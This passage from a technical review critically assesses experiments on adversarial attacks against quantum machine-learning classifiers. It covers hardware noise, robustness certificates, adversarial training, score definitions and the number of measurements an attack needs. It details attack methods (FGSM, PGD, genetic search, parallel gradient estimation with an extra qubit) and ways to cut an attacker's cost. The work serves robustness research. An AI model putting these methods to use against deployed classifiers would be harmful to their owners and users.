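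Each accuracy on the device was measured on 100 images, so sampling error alone gives 95% confidence intervals of about 85% to 96% for clean images and 80% to 93% for attacked ones. The four-point difference is about as large as its standard error, if the two sets of images are treated as independent samples. The attack may have had no effect on the device, or it may have lowered accuracy by ten points. The experiment also can't show that the hardware weakened the attack, even though accuracy fell by eight points in the ideal simulation and only four on the ion. Most of the gap between those two drops comes from the ion's lower accuracy on clean images.

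A stronger attack might have given a very different result. Jin and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which starts with 200 random images and repeatedly mixes and mutates the best ones. It scores each candidate by

F = w₀ · p_adv − w₁ · RMSE

where p_adv is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class, RMSE measures the candidate's distance from the original image, and the two weights set the balance between fooling the classifier and staying close to the original. With up to 500 rounds, one adversarial image can take 100,000 evaluations of the classifier. Jin and colleagues do not state whether these ran on the ion or in simulation. They describe the attacks as designed for each test set, which also leaves open whether the images used against the convolutional classifier were optimized against it or against the PCA version.

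They chose this method because they considered the classifier non-differentiable, which would rule out FGSM and PGD. But the rotations and measurement probabilities in their equations are smooth functions of the pixels. An ordinary computer can simulate each qubit by multiplying 2 × 2 matrices and compute the input gradient by backpropagation. An attacker who knew the settings could have run PGD in simulation and tried the images on the ion, as Ren and colleagues did with their own gradient method. The 88% is therefore an upper bound from a black-box search, which may have been weak.

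The simplicity of the circuit also makes a classical control easy to build. Jin and colleagues attribute the robustness to the way convolution averages out noise, but a classical convolutional network averages over patches too. They did not test a classical network of the same shape, so the results can't show that the qubit contributed to the robustness.

Jin and colleagues also calculated robustness certificates from the probabilities measured on the ion. Of the 100 clean images, 88 received a certificate. The device had misclassified five of these and three of the other 12, for an accuracy of 92%.

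A misclassified image can have a valid certificate because the certificate guarantees that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the classifier gives a handwritten 1 a 0.95 probability of being a "0", the formula of Guan and colleagues yields a certificate of 0.28. Every state with a fidelity above 0.72 to the original then also gets the label "0", so small changes can't correct the error. Certified accuracy therefore usually counts only predictions that are both certified and correct, which here leaves 83 of the 100 images.

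Certified images had a lower error rate, 5.7% against 25%. A real difference is plausible because confident predictions are more often right, but with so few errors, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty. As with any re-uploading circuit, the certificates also don't establish how much the pixels can change without changing the prediction.

### Simulated attacks on other processors

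Some robustness studies use quantum hardware but don't run their attacks on it. *Differentiable Architecture Search for Adversarially Robust Quantum Computer Vision* (2026) includes accuracies from IBM's Sherbrooke processor but simulates its black-box attacks. Two other studies from 2026 ran attacked inputs on quantum processors, with very different results.

Ajmal, Halunen and colleagues (2026), in *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection*, used four qubits of IBM's Fez processor. Their classifier separates normal network traffic from denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with requests. They compressed 78 measurements of each traffic flow to four numbers, one per qubit, and trained the classifier entirely in simulation. They then used FGSM, also in simulation, to change the four numbers so that malicious traffic would pass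 as normal.

On 50 malicious samples, the attack succeeded about as often on the processor as in the simulator. With changes of up to 0.3 radians in each angle, or 9.5% of the range, it succeeded 28% of the time on the processor and 30% in simulation. With changes of up to 0.5 radians, it succeeded 74% and 70% of the time. The 95% intervals for the processor run from 17% to 42% and from 60% to 84%, so the test could have missed moderate differences. Ajmal and colleagues counted a success only if the processor had classified the unaltered sample correctly, which it did for all 50.

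The transfer worked even though adapting the circuit to the chip's layout raised the number of two-qubit gates from 12 to between 27 and 42. The median error of these gates was only on the order of one in a thousand. In a separate test with clean traffic, the processor and simulator agreed on 94% of labels.

Ajmal and colleagues also compared two classifiers with the same circuit but different training. The first had an accuracy of 92.2% on clean traffic and a median output of 0.54 in absolute value on correctly classified malicious samples. The second had an accuracy of 86.8% and a median output of 0.07. In simulation, FGSM with a limit of 0.05 never fooled the first classifier, but it fooled the second on 48.9% of the samples it had classified correctly. Random changes of the same size fooled the second on 2%. The small outputs would explain the second classifier's vulnerability well, but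 the experiment does not establish that they caused it, because the two classifiers were trained with different optimizers.

Small outputs also make a hardware test harder to interpret. When Ajmal and colleagues ran the second classifier on the processor with a negligible perturbation, some predictions still changed. They attributed the changes to device error. Shot noise alone could cause such changes, because at the 1,024 shots they used, a sample with a true output of 0.02 gets the wrong label about a quarter of the time. Without a control, an experimenter could mistake these changes for successful attacks.

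A simulation in the same study does not support using noise as a defence. When Ajmal and colleagues trained classifiers under increasing depolarizing noise, accuracy on clean traffic stayed between 88% and 89%, but the median output fell from 0.54 to 0.06 and the success rate of FGSM with a limit of 0.3 rose from 33% to 53%. Uniform noise alone would not have changed any predictions, so the trained boundary must also have changed. Ajmal and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on device noise for protection, though they tested no defence and used only the one-step attack.

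The second study, *An End-to-End Multi-Stage Kill-Chain Attack on Quantum Neural Networks* (Brügmann, Herr and colleagues, 2026), used Ibex, a trapped-ion processor made by the Austrian company AQT. The four-qubit classifier sorts images of four symbols after PCA has reduced each image to 16 numbers. Brügmann and colleagues trained it in simulation, where it got 87.5% of test images right, and computed the attacks there with PGD. Each number appears in three gate angles, but the attack could change only one of them. A real image would give all three gates the same number, so the altered inputs do not correspond to real images.

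The researchers randomly picked 50 training images on which the simulated attack had succeeded and ran the clean and altered versions on the processor. Because of how the images were chosen, the simulator classified all 50 correctly before the attack and none after it. The processor classified 64% correctly before the attack and 56% after it.

The 56% is weak evidence that the device resisted the attack, which never failed in simulation. The device had already misclassified 18 of the 50 clean inputs. Its four outputs differed from the simulated ones by an average of 0.31, on a scale from −1 to 1, nearly twice the average change of 0.17 that the attack caused in simulation. Selecting inputs that an attack could flip also favours those near the decision boundary, where hardware errors are most likely to change the prediction.

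| Experiment | Training | Computing the attack | Correct on the processor, clean | Correct on the processor, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, medical images | Processor | Ordinary computer | 97 of 100 | 0 of 50 |
| Ren and colleagues, quantum states | Processor | Processor | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Jin and colleagues, digits 0 and 1 | Simulation, judging by the reported accuracy | Not stated | 92 of 100 | 88 of 100 |
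| Ajmal and colleagues, limit of 0.5 | Simulation | Simulation | 50 of 50 | 13 of 50 |
| Brügmann and colleagues | Simulation | Simulation | 32 of 50 | 28 of 50 |

The accuracies help explain when a simulated attack transfers to hardware, but they can't be used to rank the classifiers because the attacks, their limits and the selection of inputs all differ. In the experiments by Ren and colleagues and by Ajmal and colleagues, the processor reproduced the intended classifier well on clean inputs, and attacks designed in simulation worked on it. Ibex was in effect running a different classifier from the one under attack. An attack computed from Ibex's outputs might have succeeded much more often, but Brügmann and colleagues did not run one.

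## The 20-qubit benchmark and its comparison with classical networks

In the image attack by Ren and colleagues and in the attacks on the Fez and Ibex processors, a classical computer calculated the perturbations. Zhang and colleagues measured the input gradients on the quantum processor itself, so their attack targets the physical classifier rather than an ideal copy of it. Their experiment is also the largest of these, with 20 qubits. They report that a proven robustness bound is almost exact on their device, that adversarial training makes the classifier far more robust, and that hardware noise makes it over 64 times as robust as a classical network.

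### The processor and the two tasks

The processor has 72 superconducting qubits in a 6 × 12 grid, with 126 adjustable couplers between neighbours. Five qubits and four couplers don't work. Zhang and colleagues chose a chain of 20 working qubits. When many gates run at once, the median error is 0.17% for single-qubit gates and 1.98% for two-qubit gates. The two-qubit error is nearly three times that of the processor Ren and colleagues used.

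The circuit is 40 layers deep and has 181 trained parameters. Many of the layers are rotations about the z axis, which the control software carries out with practically no error by shifting the phase of later pulses. The layers form five blocks, each spanning fewer qubits than the last, and the classifier reads out only the middle qubit. This layout implies about 55 two-qubit gates. If their errors are independent, only about a third of runs have no two-qubit gate error, compared with 77% for the ten-qubit classifier of Ren and colleagues. Noise can therefore affect the results much more here.

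One task is to distinguish handwritten Qs from Ts. The images have 15 × 15 pixels, and the circuit uses the central 169. Each of these pixels sets one rotation angle, which is the pixel's value plus a trained offset. The remaining 12 angles have only an offset. After ordinary training on 500 images, the classifier got 96 of 100 test images right.

In the other task, the inputs are quantum states. The experimenters link all 20 qubits into a cluster state, an entangled chain, and rotate each qubit by an angle α. States with α below π/2 form one class and those above π/2 form the other, with no data between 3π/8 and 5π/8. The classifier reached 100% accuracy.

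### An attack on the most sensitive pixels

The attack is a version of FGSM that changes only some of the pixels. Zhang and colleagues measured the input gradients of 20 images, averaged them, and found that 15% of the pixels accounted for about 90% of the average gradient's total size. They then attacked these same pixels in every image. If the 15% refers to the 169 encoded pixels, this is about 25 pixels, so computing a gradient takes around 50 shifted circuits instead of 338.

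Leaving out the other pixels should weaken the attack only slightly. For a small perturbation ε, FGSM raises the loss by ε times the sum of the slopes' absolute values over the changed pixels, so an image whose slopes match the average would still see about 90% of the full increase. The omitted slopes are also small enough for measurement noise to reverse their signs, which would make the attack change some pixels in the wrong direction. In a 12-qubit simulation, attacking the most sensitive 25% of pixels worked about as well as attacking all of them.

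However, a fixed selection can miss an individual image's weak points and make that image look more robust than it is. The attack also takes only one step, whereas PGD takes several and recalculates the gradient at each one. The classifier could therefore be less robust to a stronger attack than these measurements suggest.

The attack on the cluster states changes the rotation angles of the eight middle qubits. Large changes can make it unclear which label is correct, and therefore whether the classifier has made a mistake. For example, if a state has α = 3π/8, an extra rotation of π/8 takes the attacked qubits to the angle that separates the two classes.

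### What the gap between the bounds measures

The certificate of Guan and colleagues guarantees the same prediction for all states within an infidelity of ½(√p₁ − √p₂)². Zhang and colleagues compared this lower bound with an upper bound from their attack. For ten inputs per task, they gradually increased the perturbation and reconstructed the state of the output qubit at each strength by tomography, which combines measurements along several axes. They used fitted curves to find the perturbation at which the probability of the correct class falls to 0.5, and took the infidelity between the clean and attacked output states at that point as the upper bound.

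On average, the upper bound exceeded the certificate by 0.00296 for the letters and 0.00325 for the cluster states. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the certificate is tight and the attack is close to optimal.

The conclusion about the attack does not follow, because both bounds describe the output qubit after the circuit has run. Suppose the clean image leaves this qubit in the state √p|0⟩ + √(1−p)|1⟩, and the attack turns it within one plane until it reaches the boundary state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. The infidelity between the two states is

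1 − ½(√p + √(1−p))² = ½(√p − √(1−p))²

The right-hand side is the certificate. With p = 0.9, both bounds are 0.2, no matter how the attack changed the image.

The same is true if the output state is diagonal, meaning that the qubit has no phase relation between |0⟩ and |1⟩ and behaves like a biased coin. An attack that reaches p = 0.5 makes the coin fair, and the infidelity between the biased and fair states again equals the certificate.

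A very good attack and a very poor one can therefore have the same gap. Suppose one attack changes the classification of a Q by altering 25 pixels by 5% of the brightness range, while another has to alter them by 60%. If both take a diagonal output state from p = 0.9 to p = 0.5, both have a gap of zero. Random changes to the pixels would also have a gap of zero if they were large enough to reach the boundary.

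A gap appears when the attack also changes the output state in ways that don't affect p. A qubit's state has three coordinates between −1 and 1, and only one of them, z, determines p. If an attack moves z from 0.5 to 0 and another coordinate from 0.1 to 0, the infidelity is 0.070 and the certificate is 0.067. This difference of 0.003 is about the size of the measured gap. Noise that destroys phase relations shrinks the other two coordinates, so it could help keep the gap small.

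How much the gap matters also depends on the size of the certificate. A gap of 0.003 is 1.5% of the certificate at p₁ = 0.9, but about 30% at p₁ = 0.6.

To learn how small an input change can fool the classifier, the experimenters would have to measure the distance between clean and attacked inputs. For the cluster states, theory gives this distance. If the attack changes the angles of eight qubits by ε each, the fidelity between the ideal clean and attacked input states is cos¹⁶(ε/2). At ε = 0.5 radians, the fidelity is 0.60, an infidelity of 0.40. The infidelity at the output qubit may be much smaller and cannot be larger, because a circuit cannot make states easier to tell apart. The letter classifier uses data re-uploading, so it has no input state to compare. The useful measure there would be the smallest pixel change that flips the label.

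Guan and Ying, in their later review of this experiment, define both bounds by the distance between input states. They nevertheless cite the gap of about 0.003 as evidence that the attack is near-optimal and the certificate tight, although the experiment measured distances at the output qubit. (Guan is also an author of the experimental paper.)

The certificate comes from p alone and the upper bound from tomography, so the small gap between them shows that two ways of measuring the output qubit agree. This is a useful check on a processor with such large readout errors.

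### How readout correction changes the certificate

Zhang and colleagues correct for the processor's readout errors with iterative Bayesian unfolding. The method starts by assuming that all results are equally likely. It then adjusts this estimate for up to 50 rounds so that applying the known misreading rates to it would give the measured results.

The correction usually increases the certificate because readout errors shrink the measured gap between the probabilities of the two classes. Suppose the true probability of the correct class is 0.9, so the corrected certificate is 0.2. With the median readout fidelities of 95.9% for |0⟩ and 89.1% for |1⟩, the measured probability would be 0.874 if the correct class is 0 and 0.806 if it is 1. Without correction, the certificate would be 0.17 for class 0 and 0.10 for class 1.

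The corrected and uncorrected values can both be valid because the certificate holds for any measurement, but they apply to different classifiers. The uncorrected certificate applies to the labels the device reports, while the corrected one applies to the same noisy circuit with perfect readout. Zhang and colleagues prefer the corrected value because they want to measure the robustness of the circuit without faults from its readout electronics.

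The corrected certificate doesn't apply to uncorrected labels. In the example, the uncorrected label of a class 1 input changes when the true probability of class 1 falls to 0.54. An attack can achieve this with an infidelity of 0.17, although the safe limit under the corrected certificate is 0.2.

The correction also depends on accurate calibration. If a qubit misreads |1⟩ less often than it did during calibration, the correction overshoots and can make the certificate too large. Zhang and colleagues ran the calibration once for the whole set of 20 qubits.

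Tomography also corrects for readout errors, so the upper and lower bounds refer to the same corrected state. A comparison at the level of 0.003 requires this. If the experimenters had corrected only the upper bound, the class 1 example would have shown a gap of about 0.1 from readout errors alone.

### The robustness score

To compare classifiers, Zhang and colleagues turn each image's sensitivity S into a score between 0 and 1:

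R = 1 / (1 + e^S)

They then average the score over 200 images, 100 from each class. In the revised paper, S is the drop in the log-odds of the correct class per unit of perturbation, where one unit is the full range of input values. At S = 4.7, for example, an attack that changes the selected pixels by a tenth of the range reduces the log-odds by 0.47, which lowers a probability of 0.90 to 0.85.

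A classifier that ignores its input has S = 0 for every image and scores 0.5, which is higher than any score in the letter experiment, though it is no better than guessing. The score is therefore meaningful only alongside accuracy on clean images. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that a classifier with absolute robustness would have to be a constant function.

The exponential also makes differences in sensitivity look much larger. At high sensitivities, R is close to e^(−S), so lowering S from 9 to 5 multiplies the score by about 54. The table lists the sensitivities implied by the reported scores, assuming that all images in a set have the same sensitivity.

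| Classifier of letters | Average score | Corresponding sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum processor, ordinary training | 0.0089 | 4.7 |
| Quantum processor, adversarial training | 0.330 | 0.7 |
| Quantum circuits, noiseless simulation | 0.040 to 0.105 | 3.2 to 2.1 |
| Classical network with 167 parameters, noiseless comparison | 0.075 | 2.5 |
| Any classifier that ignores its input | 0.5 | 0 |

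When scores are this low, a few images can determine the average. If the attack had no effect on four of the 200 images and the other 196 scored close to zero, the average would be 0.01, which is higher than the 0.0089 measured after ordinary training.

The choice of scale has a large effect on the reported improvement. Zhang and colleagues released the study in May 2025, with S defined as the change in probability, and revised it in January 2026 to use the change in log-odds. Adversarial training raised the score for letters from 0.256 to 0.458 in the earlier version, a factor of 1.8, and from 0.0089 to 0.330 in the revised version, a factor of 37. Accuracies on clean images are the same in both versions, so the new definition probably explains most of the difference.

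### Adversarial training on the processor

For adversarial training, Zhang and colleagues generated 200 adversarial examples for each task, 100 per class. Half of each training batch came from this set and half from the original data. Afterwards, the letter classifier got 88% of clean images and 87% of adversarial ones right. Its adversarial accuracy had risen, but its clean accuracy had fallen by eight percentage points. The cluster-state classifier reached 100% on both clean and adversarial examples.

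This shows that the retrained classifier resists the perturbations it was trained on. However, several details suggest that the experimenters, like Ren and colleagues, did not compute new perturbations for it.

The description of the training mentions one generated set, with no new attacks in later rounds. The mathematical explanation also treats the perturbation δ as fixed. To first order, training on both clean and adversarial images adds the term

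½ ∇ₓL · δ

to the loss, and Zhang and colleagues explain that training reduces this term by turning the input gradient away from δ. They report that the gradient's alignment with δ did fall after retraining, together with the sensitivity.

A new FGSM perturbation would change with the gradient, because it takes its signs from the gradient's components. If the whole gradient lay within 25 attacked pixels, its cosine similarity with a new perturbation would be at least 0.2, however much training had changed the gradient's direction. The alignment could be lower if the sensitive pixels had moved outside the original selection, but then an attacker would choose different pixels. Either way, the lower alignment suggests that the original perturbations no longer suited the classifier, and the score of 0.330 may be much higher than it would be under an adaptive attack.

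Zhang and colleagues do not present the training as a general defence. They write that it "essentially patches models against known attacks".

The certificates may be better evidence, because they don't depend on any particular attack. Zhang and colleagues looked at the 20% of samples with the smallest certificates after ordinary training. Retraining increased the average certificate of these samples by a factor of 4.22 for the letters and 4.74 for the cluster states. If training had only made the classifier less responsive and less confident, the score would have risen but the certificates would have fallen.

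However, the choice of samples could produce much of this increase. Suppose the certificates are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2. The lowest fifth then averages 0.02, while all samples together average 0.1. If retraining simply reshuffled the certificates among the samples, the samples that had been lowest would now average 0.1, a fivefold increase with no improvement overall. Real retraining would not reshuffle them completely, but a partial reshuffle would have a similar effect. The reported p-value of at most 0.001 does not rule this out, because the test checks whether the selected samples changed without correcting for how they were chosen. A fairer comparison would use all samples, or the lowest 20% for each classifier separately.

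### The classical network and the factor of 64

The classical network in the revised version has two hidden neurons, the units between the input pixels and the output. Its 167 parameters correspond to images of 9 × 9 pixels, while the quantum classifier used 15 × 15 images, so the two models differ in their inputs as well as in their design and noise. In the May 2025 version, the classical network had five hidden neurons, 1,136 parameters and 15 × 15 images, and the quantum classifier scored 7.31 times as high. The factor later grew to over 64, but both the classical network and the definition of sensitivity had changed.

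A 64-fold difference in score corresponds to a much smaller difference in sensitivity. The quantum classifier scored 0.0089 after ordinary training, so the classical network would have to score below 0.00014. That corresponds to a sensitivity of about 8.9, compared with 4.7 for the quantum classifier, so the classical network is about 1.9 times as sensitive on this scale.

Dividing all of the classical network's log-odds by two would raise its score without making it any harder to fool. The sign of the log-odds stays the same, so every label and every adversarial example is unchanged. But the sensitivity halves from 8.9 to 4.45, which raises the score more than 80-fold, from 0.00014 to nearly 0.012. The classical network would then score higher than the quantum one.

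Uniform hardware noise similarly lowers a quantum classifier's sensitivity without changing any label. The noise formula of Zhang and colleagues therefore plausibly explains a higher score, but it doesn't show that an attacker has to change the image more to flip its label.

The noiseless simulations help separate the effect of noise from that of the quantum circuit. Quantum circuits scored between 0.040 and 0.105, and the classical network with 167 parameters scored 0.075, so neither type had a consistent advantage. This supports the researchers' view that any advantage on the hardware would have to come from noise rather than the quantum model itself.

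The same simulations are hard to reconcile with the factor of 64. A classical score of 0.075 is more than 500 times the score this factor implies, and about eight times the hardware's 0.0089. The noiseless quantum circuits also scored higher than the quantum processor after ordinary training, although the theory predicts that noise raises the score. Differences between the circuits or data could explain this, but then the comparison can't isolate the effect of noise.

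Zhang and colleagues contrast the noiseless scores with the processor's score of 0.33. But adversarial training had raised that score from 0.0089, so the contrast combines the effects of noise and training.

A better control would be a classical network with added noise, like the one that Azimi and colleagues used in their audit.

In their supplement, Zhang and colleagues interpret the effect more cautiously than in the abstract. They describe it as gradient attenuation or gradient masking, and explain that a noisy circuit responds less to all changes in its input, including harmless ones. They think the noise on their processor is strong enough to weaken the gradients but not to erase the features that distinguish the letters. The 96% accuracy on clean images supports the claim that these features survive. They conclude that the effect is a form of regularization by the hardware "rather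 than an unconditional algorithmic superiority".

They also compare the noise to a low-pass filter that suppresses adversarial changes while letting the meaningful features through. Their derivation doesn't support this comparison, because in it the noise multiplies the responses to both by the same factor. To show that the noise acts as a filter, they would have to measure both responses with and without noise and find that the adversarial one shrinks more.

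If the noise only masks gradients, it offers little protection at 20 qubits. A 20-qubit state has about a million amplitudes, which an ordinary computer can easily store. As *When cheap gradients fail* points out, a white-box attacker who can simulate the circuit can compute the gradients by backpropagation instead of measuring them on the noisy processor.

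## The measurement cost of attacking a quantum classifier

Better hardware will reduce gate and readout errors, along with any protection those errors give against attacks. Shot noise will remain, because measurement results are random even on a perfect processor. In *When cheap gradients fail*, Li, Thapa and colleagues (2026) propose that this noise is a built-in defence. If an attacker has to measure the input gradient on the processor, the number of shots needed rises steeply with the number of input features, such as pixels. They derive this growth for a simple attack and confirm it in simulation. It protects a classifier only if the attacker has no way to find adversarial examples with fewer measurements.

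### How shot noise misdirects an attack

A classical network has no comparable overhead, because backpropagation computes the slopes for all inputs in roughly the time of five predictions, however many inputs there are. Li and colleagues timed this on small image networks with 16 to 784 inputs and found an average ratio of 5.2, with no trend as the number of inputs grew.

With the parameter-shift rule, a quantum processor has to run two shifted circuits for each feature. If the attacker uses s shots on each of d features, for a total of R = d·s, each measured slope has an error of about σ/√s, where σ² is the variance that a single shot contributes.

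The attack is a version of FGSM that moves the image a distance ε along the measured gradient ĝ, instead of using only the signs of the slopes:

δ = ε · ĝ / |ĝ|

If the measured gradient points at an angle α to the true gradient g, the loss rises by ε|g| cos α instead of ε|g|. The d errors combine into a vector of length about σ√(d/s), nearly all of it at right angles to g, so the angle is roughly σ√(d/s) / |g|. For small angles, cos α is about 1 − α²/2, and the attack falls short of the ideal one by

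ΔL ≈ ε d σ² / (2 s |g|)

To keep this shortfall constant, the attacker has to raise s in proportion to ε·d/|g|, and therefore the total R in proportion to

ε d² / |g|

One factor of d comes from having more slopes to measure. The other comes from the errors adding up, so each slope has to be measured more precisely. If ε and |g| stay the same, an image with twice as many pixels takes four times as many shots to attack.

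The exponent rises from 2 to 5/2 if every pixel may change by the same amount regardless of image size. A change of κ in each of d pixels has length κ√d, so ε grows with √d. The increase in the exponent depends on how the attacker defines success. A larger ε also strengthens the ideal attack, so a constant shortfall becomes a smaller fraction of its effect. For an attacker who accepts 90% of the ideal rise in loss, the exponent is 2 whether or not ε grows. Li and colleagues also get an exponent of 2 when they instead fix the chance of success at 50%.

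The derivation assumes that the loss is linear over the whole step and that the errors in the slopes are independent and small compared with the gradient. Li and colleagues consider all three assumptions favourable to the attacker, but in their own results at 784 pixels, the curvature of the loss slightly reduced the number of measurements the attacker needed.

### Simulated attacks on up to 784 pixels

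The simulated classifiers have four to ten qubits and 200 layers of trained gates. They classify 16- to 784-pixel images of handwritten digits or clothing.

| Case | Shots per pixel grow as | Total shots grow as |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, fixed ε and fixed gradient size | d | d² |
| Theory, ε growing with √d and fixed gradient size | d^1.5 | d^2.5 |
| Simulation, digits, ε growing with √d | d^2.00 | d^3.00 |
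| Simulation, clothing, ε growing with √d | d^2.07 | d^3.07 |

The simulated cost grew faster than the theoretical d^(5/2) because the gradients were smaller in the larger classifiers. For the digits, |g| fell as d^−0.73, a sign of a barren plateau, in which the outputs of a deep circuit respond less to any single angle as the number of qubits grows. When Li and colleagues removed the effect of gradient size, the shots per pixel grew as d^1.46, close to the predicted d^1.5.

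The exponent of 3 is therefore specific to circuits like these. It also combines the effects of adding pixels and adding qubits, because the larger images used larger circuits. Circuits that avoid barren plateaus should follow the 5/2 law, but Li and colleagues leave that test to future work.

For a 784-pixel image, an attacker needs about 700,000 shots per pixel, or 5 × 10⁸ shots in total, to come within about 15% of the accuracy drop that an exact gradient would cause. At 100 microseconds per shot, generating one adversarial example takes 15 hours, and attacking all 10,000 images in the standard test set takes 17 years.

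These times are projections for a processor that runs one circuit at a time. A chip with 156 qubits might run 15 copies of a ten-qubit circuit at once, which would cut the 15 hours to one. But present hardware could not run this classifier accurately. Its trained layers contain 2,000 two-qubit gates, and at an error rate of 0.12% per gate, about one run in eleven would complete them without an error. The encoding adds on the order of a thousand gates.

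Li and colleagues also measure the work of computing a gradient in predictions, counting 100 shots as one prediction. A gradient for a 784-pixel digit takes 50,000 predictions, against 4.4 for the matched classical network. The 50,000 predictions are 5 million shots, a hundredth of the number in the worked case, because this estimate allows the attack to fall short by a full unit of loss. With the same tolerance, a gradient for 16 pixels takes 0.38 predictions, which is 38 shots for 32 different circuits. The growth in the number of predictions as pixels are added is more informative than the number itself.

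### The test on an IBM processor

Li and colleagues also measured gradients on ibm_boston, a 156-qubit IBM processor. They used 100 images of 3 × 4 pixels and a four-qubit classifier trained in noiseless simulation. For each image, the processor ran two shifted circuits per pixel and one unshifted circuit, 25 in total, with 8,192 shots each. It processed 20 images at once on separate groups of four qubits. They then drew smaller random samples from the recorded shots to imitate attackers limited to fewer shots.

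| Shots per pixel | Accuracy under attack, simulated gradient | Accuracy under attack, gradient from ibm_boston |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46.3% | 42.2% |
| 2,048 | 12.4% | 14.0% |
| Exact gradient | 10.0% | – |

The columns are close, so on this small circuit shot noise limited the attacker far more than hardware errors did. With all 8,192 shots, the measured gradient had a median cosine similarity of 0.98 with the exact one, where 1 means the same direction. Li and colleagues attribute the gap at 2,048 shots to a small bias from the hardware. That is plausible, but the gap is 1.6 points, or less than two images out of 100, and their error bars cover only the choice of shots, not the choice of images.

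Li and colleagues calculated the prediction for every attacked image without noise, so ibm_boston affected only the attacker's gradient. These figures therefore don't measure the robust accuracy of a classifier running on that device. The experiment also used only one image size, so it can't confirm how the cost grows with d.

Measurement cost gives little protection for inputs this small. An attack with two shots per pixel, one for each shifted circuit, used 24 shots in total and fooled the classifier on 58% of images. With so few shots, the direction of the change is close to random, so much of that success may come from the size of the permitted change. Even the stronger attack, with 2,048 shots per pixel, takes fewer than 25,000 shots, or about 2.5 seconds at 100 microseconds each.

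### Attackers who can simulate the circuit

An attacker who can compute the gradient in simulation, as Brügmann and colleagues did, needs no measurements. Every classifier in the scaling study can be simulated this way, since none has more than ten qubits. Li and colleagues accept this and limit their defensive claim to circuits that are too hard to simulate. They write that quantum models "are not intrinsically harder to fool" and that only the gradient takes more measurements to obtain.

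Larger images do not necessarily make a circuit harder to simulate. The number of measurements an attack needs depends on the number of features, while the computation needed for a full simulation depends mainly on the number of qubits. With the encoding that Li and colleagues use, 20 qubits could hold a million pixels. Measuring the gradient would then be infeasible, but a simulator would need to store only about a million amplitudes.

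A circuit that nobody can simulate is also difficult to train, because its owner would normally have to train it on a quantum processor and would face the same measurement problem. The ten-qubit classifier has 6,000 trained settings, so one training gradient takes 12,000 shifted circuits per image, compared with 1,568 for an input gradient. According to *On quantum backpropagation, information reuse, and cheating measurement collapse* (2023), the time for a parameter-shift gradient grows roughly as the square of the number of settings. The owner has some advantages, since training happens once and errors average out over many updates. But a barren plateau that forces an attacker to take more measurements also shrinks the gradients the owner needs for training.

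In *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?*, Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023) examined the common ways of avoiding barren plateaus and found that a classical computer could efficiently simulate the circuit in each case, sometimes with the help of an initial round of measurements on a quantum processor. Barren plateaus occur because the calculation spreads over a space that grows exponentially with the number of qubits. Designs that avoid them keep the relevant part of the calculation in a much smaller space, which a classical computer can handle. An attacker could use this classical simulation to compute gradients without further shots.

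Cerezo and colleagues don't claim that this holds for every circuit. They construct a contrived exception and point out that a well-chosen starting point for training might also fall outside their argument. Some simulations may be efficient in theory but require too much computation in practice, and many of the results concern random settings rather than trained ones. A classifier that is both trainable and hard to simulate may therefore exist, but the study by Li and colleagues does not include one.

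### Cheaper ways to measure a gradient

The scaling law also depends on how the attacker may use the processor. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who runs one copy of the circuit at a time and has no extra qubits. They argue that such an attacker cannot save shots by measuring many gradient components at once, based on a theorem in *Trade-off between Gradient Measurement Efficiency and Expressivity in Deep Quantum Neural Networks* (2024). According to the theorem, fewer components can be measured at once in deep circuits with greater expressivity, meaning those that can perform a wider range of operations.

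*Backpropagation scaling in parameterised quantum circuits* (2023) describes exceptions, circuits whose gradient components can all be estimated in parallel, with an overhead that grows only logarithmically with the number of parameters. The simplest of these circuits use gates that can act in any order without changing the result.

The encoding gates in the simulations of Li and colleagues have this property too, because each pixel sets the phase of one basis state. The trained layers that follow prevent a simple parallel measurement, but one extra qubit would get around them. The attacker puts this qubit in an equal combination of |0⟩ and |1⟩, encodes the image and runs the trained layers. A controlled gate then reverses the sign of the output qubit's |1⟩ part if the extra qubit is in |1⟩. Finally, the attacker runs the trained layers backwards and measures all the qubits, with the extra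 one along the y axis. Each shot yields a basis state j and a sign, and their probabilities give every slope of the output z:

∂z/∂xⱼ = 2 · [ P(j, +) − P(j, −) ]

After N shots, the squared errors of all the slopes add up to at most 4/N, whatever the number of pixels. With the parameter-shift rule, they add up to d²σ²/R. The factor of d² disappears, leaving only the dependence on the size of the gradient. The circuit is longer because the trained layers run twice, so hardware errors might spoil the result today. Better hardware would make this attack easier. A re-uploading classifier would need one such circuit for each encoding layer.

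Error-corrected machines would allow other shortcuts for estimating gradients. *Optimizing quantum optimization algorithms via faster quantum gradient computation* (2017) explains Stephen Jordan's algorithm, which approximates a whole gradient by evaluating the function once, very precisely, at many points in superposition. A related method in *Provable Quantum Advantage for Dynamical Phase Transition* (2026) estimates M gradient components using resources that grow as √M, but it requires a fault-tolerant machine. The survey *Quantum algorithms* (2023) cautions that the gain depends on how the algorithm can access the function. Shot noise will remain on better hardware, but the proposed scaling law may no longer hold.

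### Attacks that need few gradients or none

Li and colleagues derive the law only for single-step attacks. For iterative attacks, they prove that a certain number of shots is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. That number grows at least as fast as d¹⁶, so it can't be used to estimate how many shots an attack actually needs.

They also simulated a five-step version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small change that still fools the classifier. It worked best with about 600 shots per pixel for 25-pixel images and 40,000 for 121-pixel images. At three of the four image sizes, the attack was up to 0.9 percentage points stronger with a moderate amount of shot noise than with an exact gradient. Taking more steps does not necessarily require more shots in total. Where the loss is nearly linear, the errors of successive small steps partly cancel, so ten steps with 100 shots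 per pixel guide the attack about as well as one step with 1,000.

An attacker can also measure fewer slopes, as Zhang and colleagues did when they attacked only the most sensitive 15% of pixels. For the same attack quality, this reduces measurement time by more than it reduces the number of circuits, because fewer slopes also produce less combined error. By the formula above, measurement time falls with the square of the number of pixels measured, so measuring 15% of them reduces it about 44-fold. If the gradient of the 784-pixel classifier were equally concentrated, the 15 hours would shrink to about 20 minutes. An attacker would need some complete gradients to find these pixels, but would have to measure those gradients only once. Measurement time would still grow as d² if the important pixels remained a fixed share of the image.

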